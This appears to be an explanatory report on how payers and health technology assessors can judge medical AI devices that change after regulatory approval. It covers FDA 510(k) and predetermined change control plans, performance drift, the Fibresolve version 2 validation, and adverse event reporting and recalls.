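# How payers and health technology assessors should evaluate AI systems that change after approval

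## Who judges medical AI, and how it changes after approval

Medical AI is software that uses patterns in past patient data to help with a clinical task, such as marking a possible tumour on a scan or estimating from vital signs who is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many of these products are legally medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes a list of the AI devices it has allowed on the market. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614.

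The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use, according to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Software seldom meets that expectation. Its maker issues new versions, the hospitals that run it replace their scanners, and the mix of patients shifts. Two years on, an insurer or a national health service can be paying for a product that works differently from the one it agreed to cover.

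### Four decisions, and who takes them

Four decisions come before a finished product enters routine use. A regulator decides whether the maker may sell it. In health technology assessment (HTA), an assessor judges whether it is worth using and paying for in a given health system, weighing benefit, cost and fairness. A payer, the body that reimburses care, decides whether to cover it and at what price. Finally, a hospital or practice decides whether to buy it.

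| Decision | Question | United States | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory authorisation | May the maker sell it for this use? | FDA | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), with approved bodies that certify devices | Notified bodies, under EU law |
| HTA | Is it worth having, given the care already on offer? | No national body; insurers' own reviewers and private institutes | National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) | Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) |
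| Coverage and payment | Who pays, for which patients, and how much? | Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers | The National Health Service (NHS), nationally and through local commissioners | Federal Joint Committee, for the statutory insurers |
| Local purchase | Does it suit this site? | Hospitals and practices | NHS trusts and general practices | Hospitals and practices |

Germany follows EU rules on which medical devices can be sold, but decides nationally which ones health insurance covers. Notified bodies, which are testing organisations that national authorities designate, certify that devices meet the conditions for sale in the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. One certificate allows a device to be sold throughout the EU. The Federal Joint Committee, which includes representatives of doctors, hospitals and insurers, decides what the statutory insurers cover and can commission IQWiG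 to review the evidence.

Local buyers in England do more of the judging than the table suggests. NICE runs four guidance programmes for digital products, according to its *Digital health* page, but it assesses only some of the products on sale. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, which describes the evidence a company should provide, so defines "evaluator" broadly enough to include NHS commissioners, buyers and local evaluators. Buyers also have a separate NHS checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria. Maudsley BRC, a London research centre that advises developers, lists the checklist's headings as clinical safety, data protection, technical assurance, interoperability, and usability and accessibility, none of which concerns value for money.

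The United States has no national HTA body with a say over coverage. By law, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, may cover only care that is "reasonable and necessary". Private insurers write their own policies. FDA authorisation helps a product's case for coverage but does not oblige Medicare or private insurers to pay.

Products can also skip a step, since a hospital that receives a fixed sum per admission can buy software out of that sum without any assessor or insurer having to examine it. Payment can even come before authorisation. Medicare is testing a payment model called ACCESS for care that relies on digital technology. The FDA generally expects devices in that model to hold its authorisation, but Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* describes a pilot called TEMPO, under which makers of certain unauthorised devices may ask the agency not to enforce that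 requirement while the model covers the care. The trade news outlet MedTech Dive reports that one participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* traces the pilot to a circular problem in which companies struggle to win authorisation or payers' business without data on outcomes in real use, while providers and payers hesitate to adopt products that lack such data.

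### What authorisation establishes

Authorisation shows that a product is acceptably safe and effective for an intended use, but not that it improves on the care patients already get or that any improvement justifies the price.

The gap is wide for AI because most products come through the FDA's 510(k) route, which makers can generally complete without a new clinical trial. Mesko found that 1,553 of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list took this route. Another 40 came through De Novo, a route for novel devices of low or moderate risk, and only 21 through premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence and applies to high-risk devices. In a 510(k) review, the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The Congressional Research Service lists the points of comparison as intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing.

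The usual comparator is another device, but a payer needs to compare clinicians who use the device with clinicians who don't. Suppose a new lung-nodule detector matches an older detector on a set of stored scans. The FDA can clear it on that basis. The payer still wouldn't know whether radiologists who use it find more treatable cancers than radiologists who work without it, or how many extra follow-up scans they order.

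Authorisation also covers only a product's intended purpose. NICE defines this as covering the condition, the target population, and when, how and by whom the product should be used. A hospital that gives a junior doctor on the night shift a tool intended for specialists may therefore be using it outside its authorisation, even if the software has not changed.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

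A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version. An adaptive algorithm retrains or updates itself after release, continuously or in batches. The FDA's glossary describes an adaptive model as one that changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan could score differently in June than in March.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes the medical AI devices marketed in the United States and the EU as generally locked. The FDA said the same in 2019 about the AI devices it had allowed onto the market so far, and added that manufacturers modified them. Akin Gump's *FDA's AI White Paper*, a law firm's commentary on the agency's thinking at the time, mentions software that detects diabetic eye disease and software that alerts doctors to a possible stroke.

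According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, EU rules assume that a product is static at certification and contain no explicit provision for approving or monitoring a self-learning algorithm. Any significant change to the algorithm requires a new conformity assessment, the review that leads to certification, so a manufacturer may freeze its model. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve a locked version. Locking the model gives certainty, but *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* notes that a manufacturer must reapply even for a real improvement, and that the process is slow.

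A locked product can still change a good deal, since its maker may release several versions and a fixed algorithm can lose accuracy when its inputs change. Generative AI, which produces text or images, is hard to classify as locked or not, because it can answer the same question differently even when nobody has altered it. The FDA singled out variable output, among other features, in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the performance of these devices may drift without any discrete modification. As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no generative AI devices.

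### Measuring accuracy

Most diagnostic AI gives each patient a score and flags every case that scores above a cut-off called the decision threshold. For example, a hypothetical tool might be used on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the person | 85 | 90 |
| Software does not flag the person | 15 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

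Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the software does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Changing the threshold for flagging tends to raise one and lower the other. If the hospital raises the threshold, the tool might flag only 70 of the people with the condition and 36 of those without it, which makes sensitivity 70% and specificity 96%. With the same model, 15 more people would go undetected and 54 fewer would have an unnecessary follow-up.

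A payer cannot tell from sensitivity or specificity how many flags are worth acting on. In the table, the software flags 175 people, and 85 of them, just under half, have the condition. If the condition became rarer, affecting only 20 people in 1,000, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 17 correct flags and 98 false ones, so about one flag in seven would be correct.

The area under the curve summarizes accuracy across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity at each possible threshold against the share of people without the condition who are wrongly flagged. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

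The area under the curve covers all thresholds, so it can hide a failure at the one threshold in use. Afdideh and colleagues retrained a sepsis model ten times and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. The original version had a sensitivity of 72%, a specificity of 93% and an area under the curve of 0.92. Before the last retraining, the team deliberately added a large batch of corrupted data. Sensitivity fell to 43%, but the area under the curve fell only to 0.91. The model still ranked patients almost as well as before, but far fewer of those with sepsis scored above the threshold. It now missed about 57 of every 100 patients with sepsis, up from about 28.

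The version just before that one passed all the team's checks, but a payer might still have objected to its false alarms, each of which someone has to answer. Although sensitivity had risen to 82%, specificity had fallen to 86%, so 14% of patients without sepsis set off an alarm, up from about 7% with the original version. The team was testing its checking procedure and chose its limits for illustration, so these figures don't show how often real products go wrong.

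### Four routes of change

A product in use can change by four routes, and who finds out depends on the route.

The most visible change after approval is a new release from the vendor. Suppose a company that sells software for reading mammograms issues a version trained on many more images, which finds more small cancers but also flags more harmless calcium deposits. The company knows this because it tested both versions, but the regulator may not know. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described the changes that call for a new submission as those that significantly affect performance, safety or effectiveness, those that alter the intended use, and major changes to the algorithm. Makers record smaller changes in their own files and can agree some larger ones with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Hospitals get a release note. Payers aren't told unless a contract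 requires it, though they may notice more repeat examinations in their claims some months later.

An AI system's performance can also change because its surroundings change, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a hospital replaces its CT scanners, and the new machines produce smoother images than those the vendor used to train its nodule detector. Small nodules now score slightly lower, and some fall below the threshold for flagging. New coding habits can have a similar effect, and the FDA also lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and user behaviour as causes, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The loss may well go unnoticed, because the radiology department knows about the scanner and the vendor knows about the model, but someone has to compare the flags with later diagnoses to find it. US quality rules do not prompt the maker to look, because,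 as Lenz explains, design changes are what trigger verification after release. Afdideh and colleagues note that nobody has to report a gradual loss of accuracy to the FDA.

*FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), written by FDA officials and published in the medical journal JAMA, argues that recurrent local monitoring after release should be central to health AI. It is not settled who should do this monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for making sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

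When an AI tool is built on another company's model, that company can cause the tool to change. For example, a small firm might sell a product that reads referral letters and suggests how urgent each one is, using a language model rented from a large AI developer. The developer updates the model, and the share of letters marked urgent rises from 10% to 14%. The developer knows it changed the model but has probably never heard of the clinics that use the product. The firm finds out if the developer tells it or if it retests its product regularly. The FDA is asking how device makers should detect such changes, and has suggested a voluntary "master file" in which model developers would give the agency confidential information. The file would help the regulator but do little for hospitals and payers, which could not read it.

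The site itself may change how it uses the product. For example, an emergency department might raise the alert threshold on its stroke software to reduce false alarms, or start letting the software decide which scans a radiologist reads first when it previously served only as a second check. Perhaps nobody but the staff who made the change will know about it, not even the next head of department. The vendor may see it if it hosts the software, but regulators and payers normally will not, even though the evidence they relied on came from the old threshold and workflow. Payers should therefore evaluate the system-in-use, meaning the model together with its settings, data sources, interface and place in the clinical workflow.

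### Three kinds of drift

Whatever the route, the change can show itself in different ways, and accuracy figures pick up only some of them.

Performance drift is any change over time in a product's accuracy in use, whatever the cause. The FDA uses the term for a decline, but improvement also matters to payers because a more sensitive tool can lead to more follow-up tests and treatment, and so change what they pay.

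Behaviour drift is a change in what a product does or how it responds, even if its measured accuracy stays the same. A new version of the mammography software could flag as many women with cancer as the old one, and as many without, but find more slow-growing tumours and fewer aggressive ones. Its measured accuracy would be the same, but patients would benefit less.

Capability drift is a change in which tasks a product can perform, including tasks nobody assessed. It hardly arises with a detector that can only score nodules, but it is a practical worry with generative tools, which accept open-ended input and can take on several tasks at once. For example, a hospital might buy a product to draft discharge letters, and an update to the underlying model might enable it to give usable answers about drug doses. Doctors might then start asking it about doses. The label would still describe a letter-writing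 tool, and monthly checks of the letters' quality would not detect the change.

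## How predetermined change control plans work

A significant change to an AI device normally requires a new application to the FDA. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test each one, then submits the plan along with the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes later without a new application.

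Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022 for all kinds of medical devices. The FDA explained how it applies to AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the December 2024 edition in August 2025. Neither edition is binding. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the newer edition, describes the same three-part plan, limits and six worked examples as in the older one.

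Plans are optional, as FDA staff reminded manufacturers in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). A manufacturer without a plan files a new application for each significant change. Plans cover only significant changes, so even a payer who could read an entire plan would not have a full list of what might change.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and it gives examples of what would generally be suitable. A manufacturer might retrain the model on more data to make it more accurate, let the product accept images from another make of scanner, or add a simple input such as the patient's age. It might also tune the product for a subgroup of the patients already covered, once the manufacturer has enough data on them.

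For each change, the manufacturer states how often it expects to issue updates, whether software or a person will apply them, and whether every customer will get the same one. A global update gives all hospitals the same new version. A local update adapts the product to one site, or even one patient, so two hospitals that buy the same product could run different models. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, which an adaptive algorithm would need, but suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software can change itself.

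The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make each change, from collecting data to releasing the new version. The manufacturer must test the model on different patients from those used to train it, and the test patients should generally come from different hospitals. The protocol lists the parts of the model that may change and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or signs of drift. It also includes the study design, statistical tests and pass mark, which the manufacturer chooses before the new version exists.

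If the new version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and hold the change back. It may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. The FDA expects the new version to be compared with both the original device and the most recent version, since a manufacturer that compared only against the most recent version could lose a little accuracy at every release and still pass each time. The last part of the protocol describes how users will hear about the release, how the manufacturer will monitor performance afterwards, and whether it can switch customers back to the earlier version.

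In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients. It then considers how the changes would affect one another and the combined effect of making them all. The FDA does not ask how the changes would affect the cost of care.

In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a company sells software for intensive care units that reads heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its change control plan is to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original. The margin is the largest loss of sensitivity at which the new version still counts as "no worse". The company collects the data, retrains the model and finds significantly fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin.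 It then updates the label, tells its customers, files a record and releases the new version. The plan allows the company to trade a little sensitivity for fewer false alarms without anyone having to ask payers, though a payer might well agree to the trade.

### Where a plan stops

By law, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA generally expects the device to also stay within its indications for use, the condition and patients described on the label. It allows limited exceptions, such as naming an additional device that the software may work with. The agency illustrates these limits with hypothetical examples.

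| Product | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Running on more smartphones, if their cameras meet the plan's specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version for patients |
| X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Raising sensitivity and supporting more X-ray machines | Flagging collapsed lungs as well |
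| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The collapsed-lung function in the third row was as accurate as the feeding-tube function, and the company had trained it on the same images, but it still needed a new application because it was a new task. In the first row, the company had only meant to improve sensitivity and then noticed that the retrained model could give warnings in advance. This is capability drift that the manufacturer found and wanted to advertise. The FDA's example does not cover a manufacturer that makes no such claim while nurses come to rely on the earlier alarms.

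Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks that the change is on the list and that it has followed the protocol. If so, it documents the change in its own quality system and releases the update. If the change is not on the list, the ordinary rules apply, and the manufacturer decides whether the change is significant enough to need an application. If the change is on the list but the manufacturer could not follow the protocol, it will usually need an application. A manufacturer that releases such a change without one has generally made its device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction. Changing the plan also usually requires a new application.

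Test results for a planned update may never reach an FDA reviewer. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its own files. When it next applies for something else, the FDA asks for a summary of the changes made under the plan but does not intend to review their adequacy again. A company seeking clearance by comparison with a device that has a plan must compare its product with the version from before the planned changes, until the updated version has its own clearance.

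### What users and the public can find out

The FDA recommends that a device's label state that it uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. As updates arrive, the label should describe each change, the data behind it and the product's current performance. It should not describe changes that the customer's version does not yet have. If the device must carry a unique device identifier, the code that distinguishes one device model from another, a new version also needs a new identifier.

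In its guidance, the agency only asks manufacturers to consider some of the things hospitals might most want to know, including whether customers can refuse an update, whether the version number appears next to each result, and whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data and tell them if the answer changes. The agency also wants the public summary of each authorisation to outline the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates, leaving out trade secrets.

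Few products have a plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) also reports how much of each plan was public. A list of modifications was published for 90%, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were public for 72%, so about a dozen of the 43 lacked at least one public element. Elements missing from the public documents may still be in the plan that the FDA reviewed.

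Among the devices with a published notification plan, 70% had plans to announce updates through changes to the label or the instructions for use. A third had plans for messages in the software's interface, 30% for written notices sent directly to customers and 18% for release notes. The plans for 55% of the devices combined two or more methods. Users learn of a label change only if they reread the label, so a hospital could miss an update that its vendor had properly announced.

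Dabek and colleagues say the low uptake may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, and that the barriers remain unidentified. For payers, low uptake has advantages as well as disadvantages. Without a plan, a significant change requires a new application, which leaves a public record. With a plan, payers lose that record but can learn years ahead what kinds of change to expect. How much they learn depends on how much of the plan is public.

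*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in a higher share of devices, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Of those 28, 15 were for radiology. This count covers a single year and fewer devices, and the two counts probably differ in which products they include. In both, at least five in six devices had no plan.

### Fibresolve version 2

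Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from some 200 other lung diseases, and when a scan is inconclusive the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a predetermined change control plan, and IMVARIA developed the second version under that plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, report on the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026).

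Version 1 used the CT scan alone. Version 2 adds a second model of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the volume of air a person can breathe out with full effort). The product combines the two models' results. If the extra information is missing, the product uses version 1.

The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 with IPF and 217 with other lung diseases.

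| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| Patients flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged patients who had IPF | 34 | 37 |

Each version flagged 63 patients, but the two versions disagreed about ten people, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Version 2 correctly flagged three more patients with IPF and raised three fewer false alarms, but these gains could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1, and for specificity from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7.

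Version 2 had to be shown to be no more than 10 points worse than version 1 on either sensitivity or specificity. It also had to clear the original study's fixed floors of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. The worst losses in the two intervals were 1.2 and 0.5 points, so it passed the comparison easily.

Ten points is a wide margin for a tool that finds 41% of cases. Losing 10 points in this group would mean missing about eight more patients, roughly a quarter of those version 1 found. The company set the margin in advance, based on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity among these 300 patients, that interval ran from 31.0% to 51.7%, so its lower end was 10 points below the estimate. The margin therefore depends on how precisely a study with 83 IPF patients can measure sensitivity, not on how many missed diagnoses doctors or patients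 would accept. A smaller study would have justified a wider margin. For specificity, the interval's lower end was only about five points below the estimate, but the same 10-point margin applied. The fixed floor offered more protection there, because a 10-point loss would have taken specificity below 80%.

The results for thin-slice scans, which 137 of the 300 patients had, matter more to a payer because Fibresolve is meant for scans of that quality. Sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5%, or one more of the 40 patients with IPF, and specificity rose from 82.5% to 84.5%, or two more of the 97 without it. Version 2 flagged 38 of these patients, 15 of whom did not have IPF. If a flag leads a doctor to start antifibrotic drugs sooner, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues hope, those 15 matter as much to an insurer as the one extra diagnosis.

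The 300 patients were also those in the pivotal study that supported the FDA's authorisation of version 1. Using them again makes the comparison fair, because any difference must come from the software, not the patients. But it gives little evidence of how version 2 performs on new patients, and the developers already knew how version 1 had done on this group. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Here the risk is probably modest, because the team trained version 2 on separate patients and the developers had no access to the diagnoses in the original study. The records are also old, dating from 2005 to 2018, and 94.7% of the patients had surgical tissue available, which suggests that difficult cases are over-represented.

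A payer could learn from this study that the update probably did no harm to accuracy, that about one patient in 30 would get a different answer, and that the product works less well in some groups. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value, both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases, so the extra inputs did not help with early disease. Version 2 also relied on the older model for the 29 of 300 patients whose lung capacity was missing. A region where fewer patients have a breathing test on file would therefore use the older model more often, or would have to pay for more tests.

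The payer would still not know whether doctors made better decisions with version 2, or whether fewer patients had biopsies. The paper compares the tool with transbronchial biopsy, in which a doctor takes samples through the airways. In patients whose diagnosis remained uncertain, version 2 identified 56.2% of IPF cases, against a reported diagnostic yield of 36.1% for the biopsy. The biopsy figure comes from other research on different patients. Version 1 had already identified 53.1% of cases, so the two versions again differ by a single patient, this time out of 32. The plan did not cover whether the new version was worth more than the old one, so these gaps are not a failing in it.

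### Pre-planned change in Europe, Britain and Canada

The EU's AI Act has a rule on pre-planned changes, but its medical device law so far does not. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a company must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", unless it defined the change in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded it in the technical documentation. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, the Act does not specify how detailed that advance description has to be, and its concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the Medical Devices Regulation. A company could therefore meet the AI Act's conditions for a pre-planned change and still need a new assessment under the Medical Devices Regulation.

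In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gives medical device makers until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It also allows the European Commission to limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.

In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed adding PCCPs to device law as part of a reform package. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the package as it stood in late August 2026, when it was still going through the legislature. Freyer and colleagues are researchers, a lawyer and an employee of the device maker Philips. They welcome the plans but expect them to help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. From the American experience,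 they conclude that the flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. A model that learns continuously does not fit, and neither does an AI agent that consults a medical database, because the agent's answers can change whenever someone updates the database. They want the Commission to issue guidance on what evidence and monitoring a change outside a plan needs, and what should trigger a reassessment.

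They also criticise the proposal for classifying software by two criteria published in 2014 by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators coordinate their rules. These are how much the software's output matters to the decision and how serious the patient's situation is. The forum's 2025 guidance adds others, including the software's autonomy, its place in the clinical workflow, its intended users and how the manufacturer manages changes. An update that leaves the diagnosis unchanged but removes the doctor from the decision would count as a change under the 2025 criteria but might not under the 2014 ones.

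The UK has not yet written PCCPs into its device regulations. The MHRA supports their use, and in 2023 it published guiding principles for them jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles require anticipated changes to be clearly defined and verifiable, but they do not by themselves entitle a company to skip a review. In Britain a manufacturer still has to decide whether each change is significant, without formal guidance written for AI.

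### When is a change significant?

In February 2026 the MHRA brought together people from industry, universities, the NHS and NICE to test a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change to an AI device is significant. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the discussion and states that it is not agency policy. The test cases were three real products: a tool that identifies possible skin cancers in pharmacies, one that helps to identify inherited eye diseases, and a language model that summarises patient notes.

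The flowchart starts with the intended purpose. Participants thought a change of purpose was important but not the only thing that could make an update significant. They broadly agreed that moving a product from professionals to the general public is significant, and that moving from adults to children probably is too. They disagreed about products whose stated purpose is already very broad. If a manufacturer has declared its tool suitable for "all patients", extending it to a group that was scarce in the training data may change the balance of benefit and risk without changing the stated purpose. Some participants thought a plan could cover such an extension, and others did not.

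The second stage looks at the product and the model. Most participants thought new data to support a new population would be a significant change, while more data from a population already covered might not be. Continuous training worried them because, on a strict reading, it could produce an endless series of significant changes. They pointed out that small interface changes, such as a shifted decimal point or a switch to voice input, can be dangerous. Giving the software more autonomy or reducing human oversight seemed likely to be significant, though nobody was sure how to classify such changes. Participants felt a manufacturer should not be able to include a change in a plan if it cannot monitor the effects, but there is no agreed minimum for monitoring.

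The third stage of the flowchart covers the impact of the change and how the regulator should respond. Participants agreed that a change that raises the device's risk class must go through a formal reassessment. For other changes, some wanted the regulator involved in most cases, while others thought a lighter, targeted review would often be enough even for a significant change. Participants also noted that existing risk-management standards help a manufacturer predict harm, but that a loss of performance may show only once the device is used with patients and in workflows unlike those in the test. This is a problem for any PCCP, because the manufacturer bases its decision on tests done before release.

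Participants agreed most strongly that several minor updates can together alter a device's risks and clinical effect, but they could not say at what point it becomes a new product. They were also unsure when bug fixes and security updates stop being maintenance. The FDA's impact assessment covers the combined effect of the changes in a plan, but not the minor changes that manufacturers make outside one. No one tracks a hospital's own changes to settings or workflow. A payer that wants to know whether it is still buying the product it assessed would also have to count these changes outside the plan, and can set its own threshold for reassessing the product.

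## What regulators see after approval

Regulators rely on post-market surveillance, the monitoring that they and manufacturers do once a product or an update is in use. In the United States, this monitoring relies mostly on adverse event reports, each of which describes a single incident. These reports work fairly well for problems like a screen that freezes during surgery, but badly for a model that misses slightly more cancers each month, because no single missed cancer looks like a fault.

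### From incident to recall

When stroke software fails to flag a blocked artery, the patient may be treated too late. If the radiologist connects the delay with the software, they tell the hospital's safety office or the vendor. US rules require manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain events to the FDA. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent a serious risk to public health.

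The report goes into MAUDE, a public FDA database, labelled as a death, an injury or a malfunction. Other codes describe the kind of problem, such as a software fault, a wrong output or a user error. A cluster of similar reports may prompt the manufacturer or the FDA to investigate.

A manufacturer that finds a defect may recall the product. The FDA's definition of a recall covers correcting a product as well as removing it, so recalling software can simply mean fixing it (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). Manufacturers nearly always recall products voluntarily, though the FDA can order a recall.

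All this depends on someone noticing the problem and reporting it. Clinicians often don't connect harm with a device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is uncommon, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a systematic review protocol.

### Why a slow decline produces no report

The hypothetical tool from the first section flags 85 of every 100 people with a condition. If its sensitivity falls to 75%, it misses 25 people instead of 15. A doctor investigating one of those misses will find that the software ran normally and gave a score below the threshold. The label already states that the tool will miss some patients, and nobody can tell which ten misses are the extra ones.

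Babic and colleagues make the same point about tools that estimate risk. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high. Detecting this requires the results for all 100 patients, and an adverse event report covers one.

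The FDA's reporting rules do not cover a change in the mix of patients, a change in how patients' characteristics relate to disease, or a tool that is merely unhelpful. Doctors who find a triage tool useless may ignore it, and neither they nor the manufacturer would normally think of that as a malfunction.

To test the database, Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Most reports about the laboratory system concerned misidentified microbes. Some reports about the glucose monitor turned out to involve user mistakes, including one person's use of expired test strips. The data included two deaths, both unrelated to the device according to the report text.

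The reports also lack details needed to detect drift. None of the 943 included the location of the event, so nobody could use them to see whether errors were rising at one hospital after it changed scanners. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. There is no record of how often people use each device, so a rise in reports could mean that the device got worse or that people used it more.

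Other counts of device reports also leave the AI's role unclear. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) classed 108 of 429 reports (25.2%) as potentially related to AI and found that another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted at least 1,401 reports about AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

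These studies show that adverse event reports would be a poor way to find drift. They can't show how much drift there has been, because the data leave out unreported problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. That could mean that AI devices are safer, or that their failures are harder to notice.

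Regulators are more likely to hear about harm that is sudden and serious. Reuters looked at TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people. The reports are unconfirmed, and the current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused the injuries. The counts aren't adjusted for the number of operations. Still, a payer could make the same comparison for any product with a known update date, and treat a jump in reports as a reason to ask questions.

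### What recalls can and cannot show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 (6.3%) in 182 recall events. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault in several products counted several times.

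Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Still, 96.6% of the cleared devices had no recall in their first year.

The manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delayed or lost function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards. They attributed the other two to changes made after the product went on sale.

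Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and those made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues adjusted for the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for the number of units sold. Large companies may therefore have more recalls partly because more people use their products and find the faults. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

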